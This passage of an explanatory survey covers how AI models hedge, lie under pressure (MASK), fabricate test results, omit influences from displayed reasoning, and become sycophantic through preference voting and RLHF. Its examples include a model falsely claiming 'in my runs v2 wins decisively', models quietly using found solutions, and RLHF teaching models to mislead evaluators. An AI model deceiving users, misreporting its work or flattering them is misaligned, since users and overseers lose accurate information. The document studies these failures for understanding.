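taking the average over the claims in the answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model states flatly that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and eight of the 20 further answers give another year. Its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence 0.6, so it scores 0.6. If it had used a hedge that readers take to mean about 60%, it would have scored 1. The formula penalises needless hedging as much as false certainty.

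Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions, weighting the results so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With no instruction to express doubt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers told them to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, but most scores barely changed.

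Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 0.75, although its hedges would give no clue to which answers it doubted. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more, whether or not it doubts the answers it hedges. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results and found only a weak correlation.

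Tao and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion when they repeated the instruction with newer models, though they compared the hedges with correctness rather than with the models' own confidence. The benefit varied greatly. On very hard questions, the chance that a right answer from Claude Sonnet 4 sounded surer than a wrong one rose from 62% to 82% with the instruction. For GPT-5 it rose only from 50% to 53%, which is close to guessing.

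They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge according to how consistent its repeated answers were. The training examples didn't show which of its answers were right. For this model, hedging more honestly also made the hedges more useful to a reader. On easier questions, the chance that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one rose from 50% to 73% without any instruction to hedge, though on the hardest questions it reached only 58%.

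Perhaps each model uses hedges consistently but in its own way. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would mislead new users, but regular users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think".

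Within one set of questions, the model's average confidence when it used a phrase such as "I think" predicted its confidence in new sentences containing that phrase, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. A user who had learned what "I think" meant in answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

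The phrases also differed little in the confidence they stood for. For GPT-5, the standard deviation between phrases was about 16% of their average. If that average were 80%, most of its phrases would stand for a confidence between 67% and 93%. The phrases kept a fairly stable order from one set to the next largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users can therefore learn more from whether an assistant hedges than from whether it writes "probably" or "I believe". However, these models had instructions to mark their uncertainty, which many assistants seldom do unprompted.

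### Lying under pressure

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, MASK, to separate lying from being mistaken. It contains 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Separately, they give it a prompt in which the truth conflicts with another goal, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts the belief shown by its other answers, and it is inaccurate if that belief is false, whether or not it lied.

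Most of the 30 models tested in 2025 lied under pressure in more than a third of cases. The rate was 63% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also tended to lie more (0.60).

People wrote the prompts specifically to elicit lies, so these rates don't show how often the models lie in ordinary use. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story, while others ask for disinformation aimed at somebody else. A model that writes a false press release on request is helping its user deceive others, which is a different fault from deceiving its user. The definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, but Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios instead of testing whether the models had it.

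The usual honesty score can also mislead, because it is 100% minus the rate of lying, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. In the original tests, no model gave an openly honest answer more than 46% of the time, and much of the rest was evasion. *Smarter models lie less*, which disputes the link between scale and lying, criticises this way of scoring. Scale Labs acknowledges on its *MASK* leaderboard that models with unclear beliefs get higher scores, and reports that roughly 25 to 35% of responses are evasive or belief-free.

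Scores on that leaderboard now run from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, while an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most continued the old pattern of being highly accurate but no more honest than their scale would predict, but two were very accurate and also much more honest than the trend suggested. Developers' choices in training probably explain more of these differences than scale does.

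Progress can also reverse. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives a MASK score of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a lower score than for any Claude model released since that preview. The new model was more likely to assert things it had elsewhere called false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its system prompt steered it that way. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and users normally can't see it. System prompts can also improve honesty. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* reports an improvement of about 12% from an instruction to "always be honest". The same model can therefore sound equally friendly on two services but be more honest on one of them.

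### Omissions and invented work

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so the assistant that keeps quiet about the car's brakes would pass. Anthropic tested one kind of omission by giving models programming tasks whose solutions were in the project files, for example in a newer copy of the same software. Using such a solution may be reasonable, but a user who isn't told will assume the model worked it out. Claude Mythos 5.1 used one without saying so 70.1% of the time. Several other Claude models did so at similar rates, and the sample was too small to rank them reliably.

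Anthropic also describes a real case in which an early version of the model confidently presented invented evidence. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, offered two strategies, and wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that conversation. Anthropic examined the case with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. At the point where the false claim appeared, the descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session". In other conversations, they suggested that the model had treated a caveat as important and then left it out.

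If those descriptions are right, the model was not simply mistaken. But another model generates them, and it can make errors. Anthropic also looked mainly at conversations its monitoring had already flagged, so the cases show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. The user saw only a specific, competent-sounding test report.

### Is displayed reasoning an honest cue?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some assistants let users read it. This reasoning appears to show how the model reached its answer. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. When a model follows a misleading hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

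A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged what had influenced them as little as 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found higher rates in a wider range of models, but the figure depended on the judge. One automated judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint the model had been given in 69.7% of cases, and another found that it did in 82.6%. For hints that invited sycophancy, the two differed by 43 percentage points. It is evidently hard to say whether "the user thinks it's B, and B does seem plausible" admits that the user's opinion influenced the answer or only mentions that opinion.

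Models acknowledged social pressure less often than they acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule. This is unfortunate for users, who put social pressure on assistants whenever they reveal which answer they hope for.

The final answer reveals even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a keyword search in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A keyword can appear without any admission that the hint influenced the answer, so both figures may be too high, but the gap is large. People who read only the answer would usually miss the hint's role.

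When an assistant shows its reasoning, an admission that something influenced the answer is more informative than the lack of one. Suppose a user's stated opinion sways one answer in five, and the assistant never admits an influence that wasn't there. If it admits 25% of real influences, the lack of an admission lowers the chance that the opinion swayed the answer only from 20% to about 16%. If it admits 82.6% of them, the chance falls to about 4%. Users can't know which rate applies. But admissions do occur. When Claude Mythos 5.1 went along with conspiracy theories, it recognised in its reasoning that they were false and judged them low in harm.

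### What users can tell from a conversation

A dishonest assistant does not reliably sound different from an honest one. When people got no feedback, an assistant that argued for wrong answers persuaded them about as often as one that argued for right answers. Reading an assistant's reasoning may not help users tell the difference much either, because it could make wrong answers more convincing, as the fictional assistant Theta's explanations did.

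A sycophantic assistant will admit to errors it hasn't made, so an admission of error is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. When users object, it admits all of its real errors but also abandons 40% of its right answers, the rate for the default model in Naveed and Fain's tests under repeated pressure. If users object to 100 answers, it will make 52 admissions, only 20 of them about real mistakes. The other 32 are dishonest, however humble they sound, if the assistant would still give its original answer to anyone who didn't object.

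Users can check an assistant's sincerity with a rough version of the researchers' method, by asking the same question in several new conversations with any memory feature switched off and without revealing which answer they prefer. If the answers vary, the assistant had less reason to be certain than a plain statement suggested. If the new answers agree with each other but differ from what the assistant said under pressure, it was probably giving way to the user. Answers that agree throughout suggest sincerity, but they may still be wrong.

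## What people reward when they compare two assistants

People find it hard to tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, but they readily say which of two answers they prefer. Public voting platforms have collected hundreds of thousands of these choices. Most experiments vary a cue that researchers chose in advance, whereas these votes compare answers to people's own requests, so analysts can look for whatever the winning answers have in common.

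### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a message and gets replies from two anonymous models. The visitor picks the better reply or declares a tie, and then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform gathered more than 240,000 votes in its first months. Voters can still favour a reply for its manner, even though hiding the names stops them from favouring a particular company.

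Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced stronger opponents. Analysts therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each assistant a strength and finds the strengths that best fit the record of who beat whom. A version that allows for style adds one more term:

chance that a voter prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w × d)))

Here sA and sB are the two assistants' strengths, d is the difference between their answers in some style feature, such as length, and w is the weight voters give that feature. Suppose A and B are equally strong, A's answer is one unit longer (d = 1), and w is 0.25. A then gets 56% of the votes. If B were stronger by 0.25, A's extra length would cancel that advantage and the two would split the votes evenly.

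Winning 56% of votes can move an assistant a long way up a ranking. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An assistant whose answers were always one unit longer would gain about 43 points. In a sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's description of its ranking software, seven neighbouring models spanned only 18 points.

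### Length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for length, headings, lists and bold type. It divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but for almost nothing when they have 500 and 520. It then rescaled each feature to make the weights comparable.

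The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Models that the votes could not clearly separate share a rank.

| Model | No style terms | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

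Five of these models either moved two or more ranks or did not move at all, depending on their style, while the leader stayed first under every method. Style therefore explained only part of the ranking. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length, so its plain layout had probably lost it more votes than its brevity had.

A second platform, run by Scale AI, occasionally interrupts a user's chat to offer a rival reply alongside the one from the current model. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that when one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%, with the rest ties. After Scale AI corrected for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, as both tended to write long answers.

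OpenAI's o3 often wrote plain text where other models used headings and lists, and it rose from ninth to fifth in Scale AI's ranking when the company corrected for formatting alone.

Voters on Scale AI's platform also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with careful thought. Slower models may also have given better answers in ways the analysis didn't capture. In comparisons between versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, the extra thinking helped on hard questions but made little difference on the easier ones, which made up most of the set.

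### Is a preference for length a mistake?

Controlling for length helps separate style from substance only if length is mostly a matter of style. When a good answer has to be long, the correction takes away credit the assistant had earned. LMSYS gives the example of working through a problem step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Because the analysts did not assign lengths at random, their weights combine the appeal of length with that of whatever tends to accompany it.

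At least some of the preference for longer answers is probably a bias, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the same answers. A ranking corrected for length is therefore better treated as a second estimate than as the true order. If an assistant ranks highly both with and without the correction, its position probably doesn't depend much on wordiness. But when an assistant drops ten places, readers can't tell from the votes how much of the drop is justified.

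### Cheerful, neutral and rude answers

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the analysis. A language model sorted the assistants' tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The table compares the weights with those from the year before.

| Feature | Weight in 2024 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
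| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | | −0.003 |
| Emojis | | −0.004 |

Length still mattered far more than anything else. The formatting weights are small partly because long answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 analysis, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

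Voters leaned towards cheerful answers, but this preference appears much weaker in the weights than in the raw results. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but every weight for tone was less than a fifth of the weight for length. Cheerful answers may have won so often partly because they were also longer or came from better models. Emojis made almost no difference.

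Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask for insults ("Roast me") and are disappointed by a half-hearted attempt. So the same tone can please one voter and put off another, depending on what they asked for.

Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking after the correction for style and tone. Grok-3 fell, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, according to a platform statement quoted by Willison (2025).

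LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes these weights as fairly stable over time. But they depend on the task. In August 2025, LMArena stopped correcting its ranking of search assistants for style because style affected those votes differently. For instance, voters in Search Arena also favoured answers with more citations.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both effects in several of its rankings. The preference for the left is easier to call a bias than the preference for length, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to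 do with its quality.

### Errors that voters miss

An assistant's confidence can also affect how people judge its facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that people's feedback underrepresents factual errors and is biased by how assertive an answer sounds, according to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Raters are therefore more likely to miss an error if the assistant states it firmly. Petrova and colleagues also describe a study by Junlong Li and others, in which people were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were and cared more than the models did about whether an answer supported their stance.

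A less accurate assistant can win more votes by writing longer answers. Suppose one assistant is right 95% of the time and another 85%, independently of each other. The less accurate one writes longer answers, which earn it 56% of the votes when voters see no difference in accuracy. If only one answer is wrong and the voter notices, the voter picks the right one. If voters notice one in five of these errors, the less accurate assistant wins about 55% of the votes, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

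Even voters who noticed every error would split their votes about equally between the two assistants. Both assistants would be right or both would be wrong on more than 80% of questions, so style would still decide those votes. A ranking by votes can therefore be a poor guide to which assistant to believe, especially on easy questions.

### Finding what voters reward

LMSYS and Scale AI chose which features to measure, while *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find them. The program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. It learns to represent each difference with about four features from a set of 32. A language model reads examples and describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's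 chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The researchers applied this to seven collections of preference data. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
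| PRISM (often about contentious topics) | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and omits criticism | +12 |

Voters in these collections often wanted opposite things, so a developer who combined all of their votes would train a model on contradictory preferences. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena, but of the features compared across collections, it was the one PRISM's raters disliked most. Jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in Anthropic's data. PRISM's raters disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take a position, and preferred answers that discussed several views.

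Several of the features people reward have little to do with whether an assistant deserves trust, and some make it less trustworthy. People penalize uncertainty, which matches the bias against hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data. They also prefer optimistic answers that omit criticism, which resemble sycophancy. On Chatbot Arena, an assistant lost only about 3 points for claiming it could generate images rather than admitting it couldn't. Many of the refusals that voters punished were appropriate responses to toxic requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the most extreme of these votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

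A preference can also depend on the questions people asked. In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the requests. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of these raters were politically left of centre or in the centre. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

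These features improve on guessing about two thirds as much as a conventional prediction model does, so they leave out some of what voters respond to. Like the length weights, they are only correlated with votes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate those votes. The results therefore show what people reward in advice, opinion and casual conversation, but not how they weigh style against a fact they can check.

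*Feedback Forensics* (2025) is free software that measures which personality traits people's choices encourage in datasets such as PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and how models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families differ in those traits. Developers could use it to see what sort of character a set of votes would favour before training a model on those votes.

### The preferred assistant and the trusted one

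Most platforms ask only which answer is better. Petrova and colleagues at the research recruitment company Prolific also asked about trust. In their HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared pairs from a set of 28 models. Each person chose a topic and sent every message to both models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, including one about the overall winner and one called "Trust, Ethics & Safety", which covered reliability, openness, ethical conduct and safety.

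People called a tie on overall preference in only 10% of comparisons, but they called a tie on trust in 65%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall without finding it more trustworthy than the other.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties. The models may have become similarly safe, or an ordinary chat may give people too little information to tell them apart. The second explanation seems likely to account for many of the ties, since more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and a request for a recipe rarely tests whether an assistant will admit a mistake or keep to its principles.

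When people saw a difference in trust, they often preferred the model they trusted more, but not always. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both overall and on trust. Mistral's Magistral Medium was among the top five overall and second for how smoothly it conversed, but 12th on trust. The trust ranking is based on the minority of comparisons that weren't ties, so Magistral's low rank doesn't necessarily mean that many people distrusted it. If 100 people compared two models, 65 called a tie on trust and the rest split 20 to 15, one model would rank above the other even though only 20 people found it more trustworthy.

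Petrova and colleagues compared rankings and found that the preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 13th on HELM, a collection of standardised tests. Those tests measure different abilities from the ones people need in a chat, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong.

Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. These rankings measure overall preference, so they don't show that age groups trust different assistants. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also finds substantial disagreement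 between groups of voters on Chatbot Arena.

These differences affect any ranking based on volunteers. On Scale AI's platform, the median user was 31 and 89% had at least some university education. People also differ within such groups. Bulleted lists won easily overall in the Community Alignment data, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, so an assistant that the average voter likes could annoy nearly a fifth of its users with its layout alone.

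### What a vote leaves out

Voting platforms don't require people to check facts before they vote. People in other studies rarely opened the sources they were given, so most voters probably judge an answer's accuracy from what they already know and how it reads. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may vote mainly on whether the answer seems competent.

A vote also reflects very little of what makes an adviser trustworthy. In the Chatbot Arena data from 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and only 18% of requests involved more than one turn. HUMAINE's conversations had a median of six turns, but they still ended before anyone could act on the advice.

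Preference votes can still be useful evidence. Someone choosing an assistant to help write party invitations may care most about tone and layout, and votes directly measure how appealing people find them. For research or medical advice, a high rank is a reason to expect answers that are pleasant or look thorough, but a test of accuracy on similar questions would be much more informative.

Arena has begun to measure behaviour as well. Since June 2026, its ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks for users) has used signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes and whether the agent responds to correction. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and claims to have finished work that the agent hasn't done. Users may not notice these failures at the time, so their votes might not reflect them.

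## How training shapes an assistant's personality

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model has no settled manner. It can continue a conversation like a patient teacher or an angry commenter, because its training text contains both. Developers give it a steadier character in later stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

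Some of the scores depend on whether an answer is correct or safe. Others come from people's judgements of which answer is better, and training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a vote to a score

Suppose someone asks whether an aluminium coffee pot can go in the dishwasher. One response reads, "Great question! Yes, absolutely, pop it in and enjoy your evening!" Another reads, "Probably not. Dishwasher detergent can discolour and corrode aluminium." The second answer is cooler and less certain, but it is right. A rater who has never owned such a pot and doesn't look it up picks the friendly one.

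People can't rate every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a question and an answer and produces a single score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the error that its training reduces:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

R is the score, and σ converts a difference between two scores into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula doesn't take into account whether either answer is correct. If both coffee-pot answers start with the same score, the predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Once training has raised the chosen answer's score 2 points above the other's, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

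This one pair doesn't show whether the rater liked the greeting, the certainty or the claim about dishwashers. The claim will hardly affect later scores, since few other questions concern coffee pots. But greetings and expressions of certainty appear in thousands of pairs, so the reward model can learn even a slight tendency among raters to choose them, whether or not they are valid cues.

### From a score to a habit

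The assistant then trains to score well without moving too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is how strongly training favors reward. If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score the warmer one about 0.2 higher. An assistant that wrote warmly half the time before this training will then do so 55% of the time if β is 1, but 88% of the time if β is 10. Training can therefore turn raters' slight preference into the assistant's normal manner.

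This doesn't have to make the assistant less accurate. An answer that is warm, confident and correct would score highest, and a model can often write one when it has learned the answer. High scores and accuracy conflict when the model hasn't learned the answer and a confident guess outscores "I'm not sure", or when the user has made a mistake and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it.

Training can amplify a model's tendency to endorse a particular mistake only if the model already endorses it sometimes. Whether it does so depends largely on whether agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues measured this with factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the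 higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the best-scoring of many responses made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

### False answers that win

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in Anthropic's data. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. Being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

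"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used the reward model that helped train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to score responses to 266 misconceptions. Responses that agreed with the misconception scored higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions, agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

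Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason to feel flattered. They had no internet access, and some probably just found the false argument convincing. The researchers had made the agreeing responses unusually persuasive by choosing each from 4,096 attempts.

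Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' opinions and to repeat their mistakes as reinforcement learning went on. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training probably contributed.

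### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people it has succeeded. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

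For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. The table compares the models before and after training.

| Task and basis of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
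|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

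Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Programs written after training were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One faulty program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its failures were easier to notice.

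When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model did get better at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The harm therefore came from rewarding answers that evaluators would approve, not from reinforcement learning in general. Both models were small even for 2024. Today's leading models would make fewer errors on these questions, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

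### Rewarding stated confidence

Leng and colleagues added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even if raters had rejected the answer. Models also stated high confidence more often after being trained with human feedback.

The researchers tried two corrections. One gave the reward model extra training so that high confidence raised the scores of answers that raters had chosen and lowered the scores of answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and changed how training used its scores:

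adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here "score" means the answer's score without its confidence line. When an answer scores one point below the recent average, the assistant loses another 0.8 points if it stated 90% confidence, but gains 0.8 if it stated 10%. The assistant does best if it sounds sure only when its answer is likely to score well.

Both corrections improved calibration in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with accuracy similar to or better than standard training's. On school math problems, for example, the extra training for the reward model cut Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. But both corrections use raters' preferences as a substitute for the right answers, so the wrong answer about the coffee pot would still score higher for sounding certain.

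### What has changed since

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five public reward models, four of them among the best available, were biased against hedging. All five gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated plainly than when they were introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer contained this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

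This bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers recorded the numbers inside each reward model as it processed hedged and plain answers, calculated the average difference between the two, and removed that component. Afterwards, the reward models tended to favour a plain answer on questions they could answer and a hedged one on questions they couldn't.

Efforts to correct reward models' old preference for long answers went too far in several newer models, which sometimes scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. The bias towards agreement was harder to correct. Reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing the component linked with agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one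 bias can redirect training towards others. The reward models behind leading commercial assistants may behave differently from these public ones.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question how much of the problem comes from raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they compared how agreeable the chosen and rejected responses were in three preference datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

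| User's claims | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most cases the two responses were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, which weakens the idea that raters simply want flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly where it was least justified. Even well-founded choices can cause problems if a reward model trained on them learns to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

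### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

According to OpenAI's review, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", OpenAI wrote. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

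The update also passed the company's checks. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was much the same kind of evidence as the ratings used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that the model had become too eager to please.

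OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over personality problems, even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be enough, since people in the three-week experiment still found the sycophantic assistant appealing at the end.

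### A version of Llama 4 made for voters

In the same month, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The launch text, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released to the public. According to AiNews, Meta said it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality".

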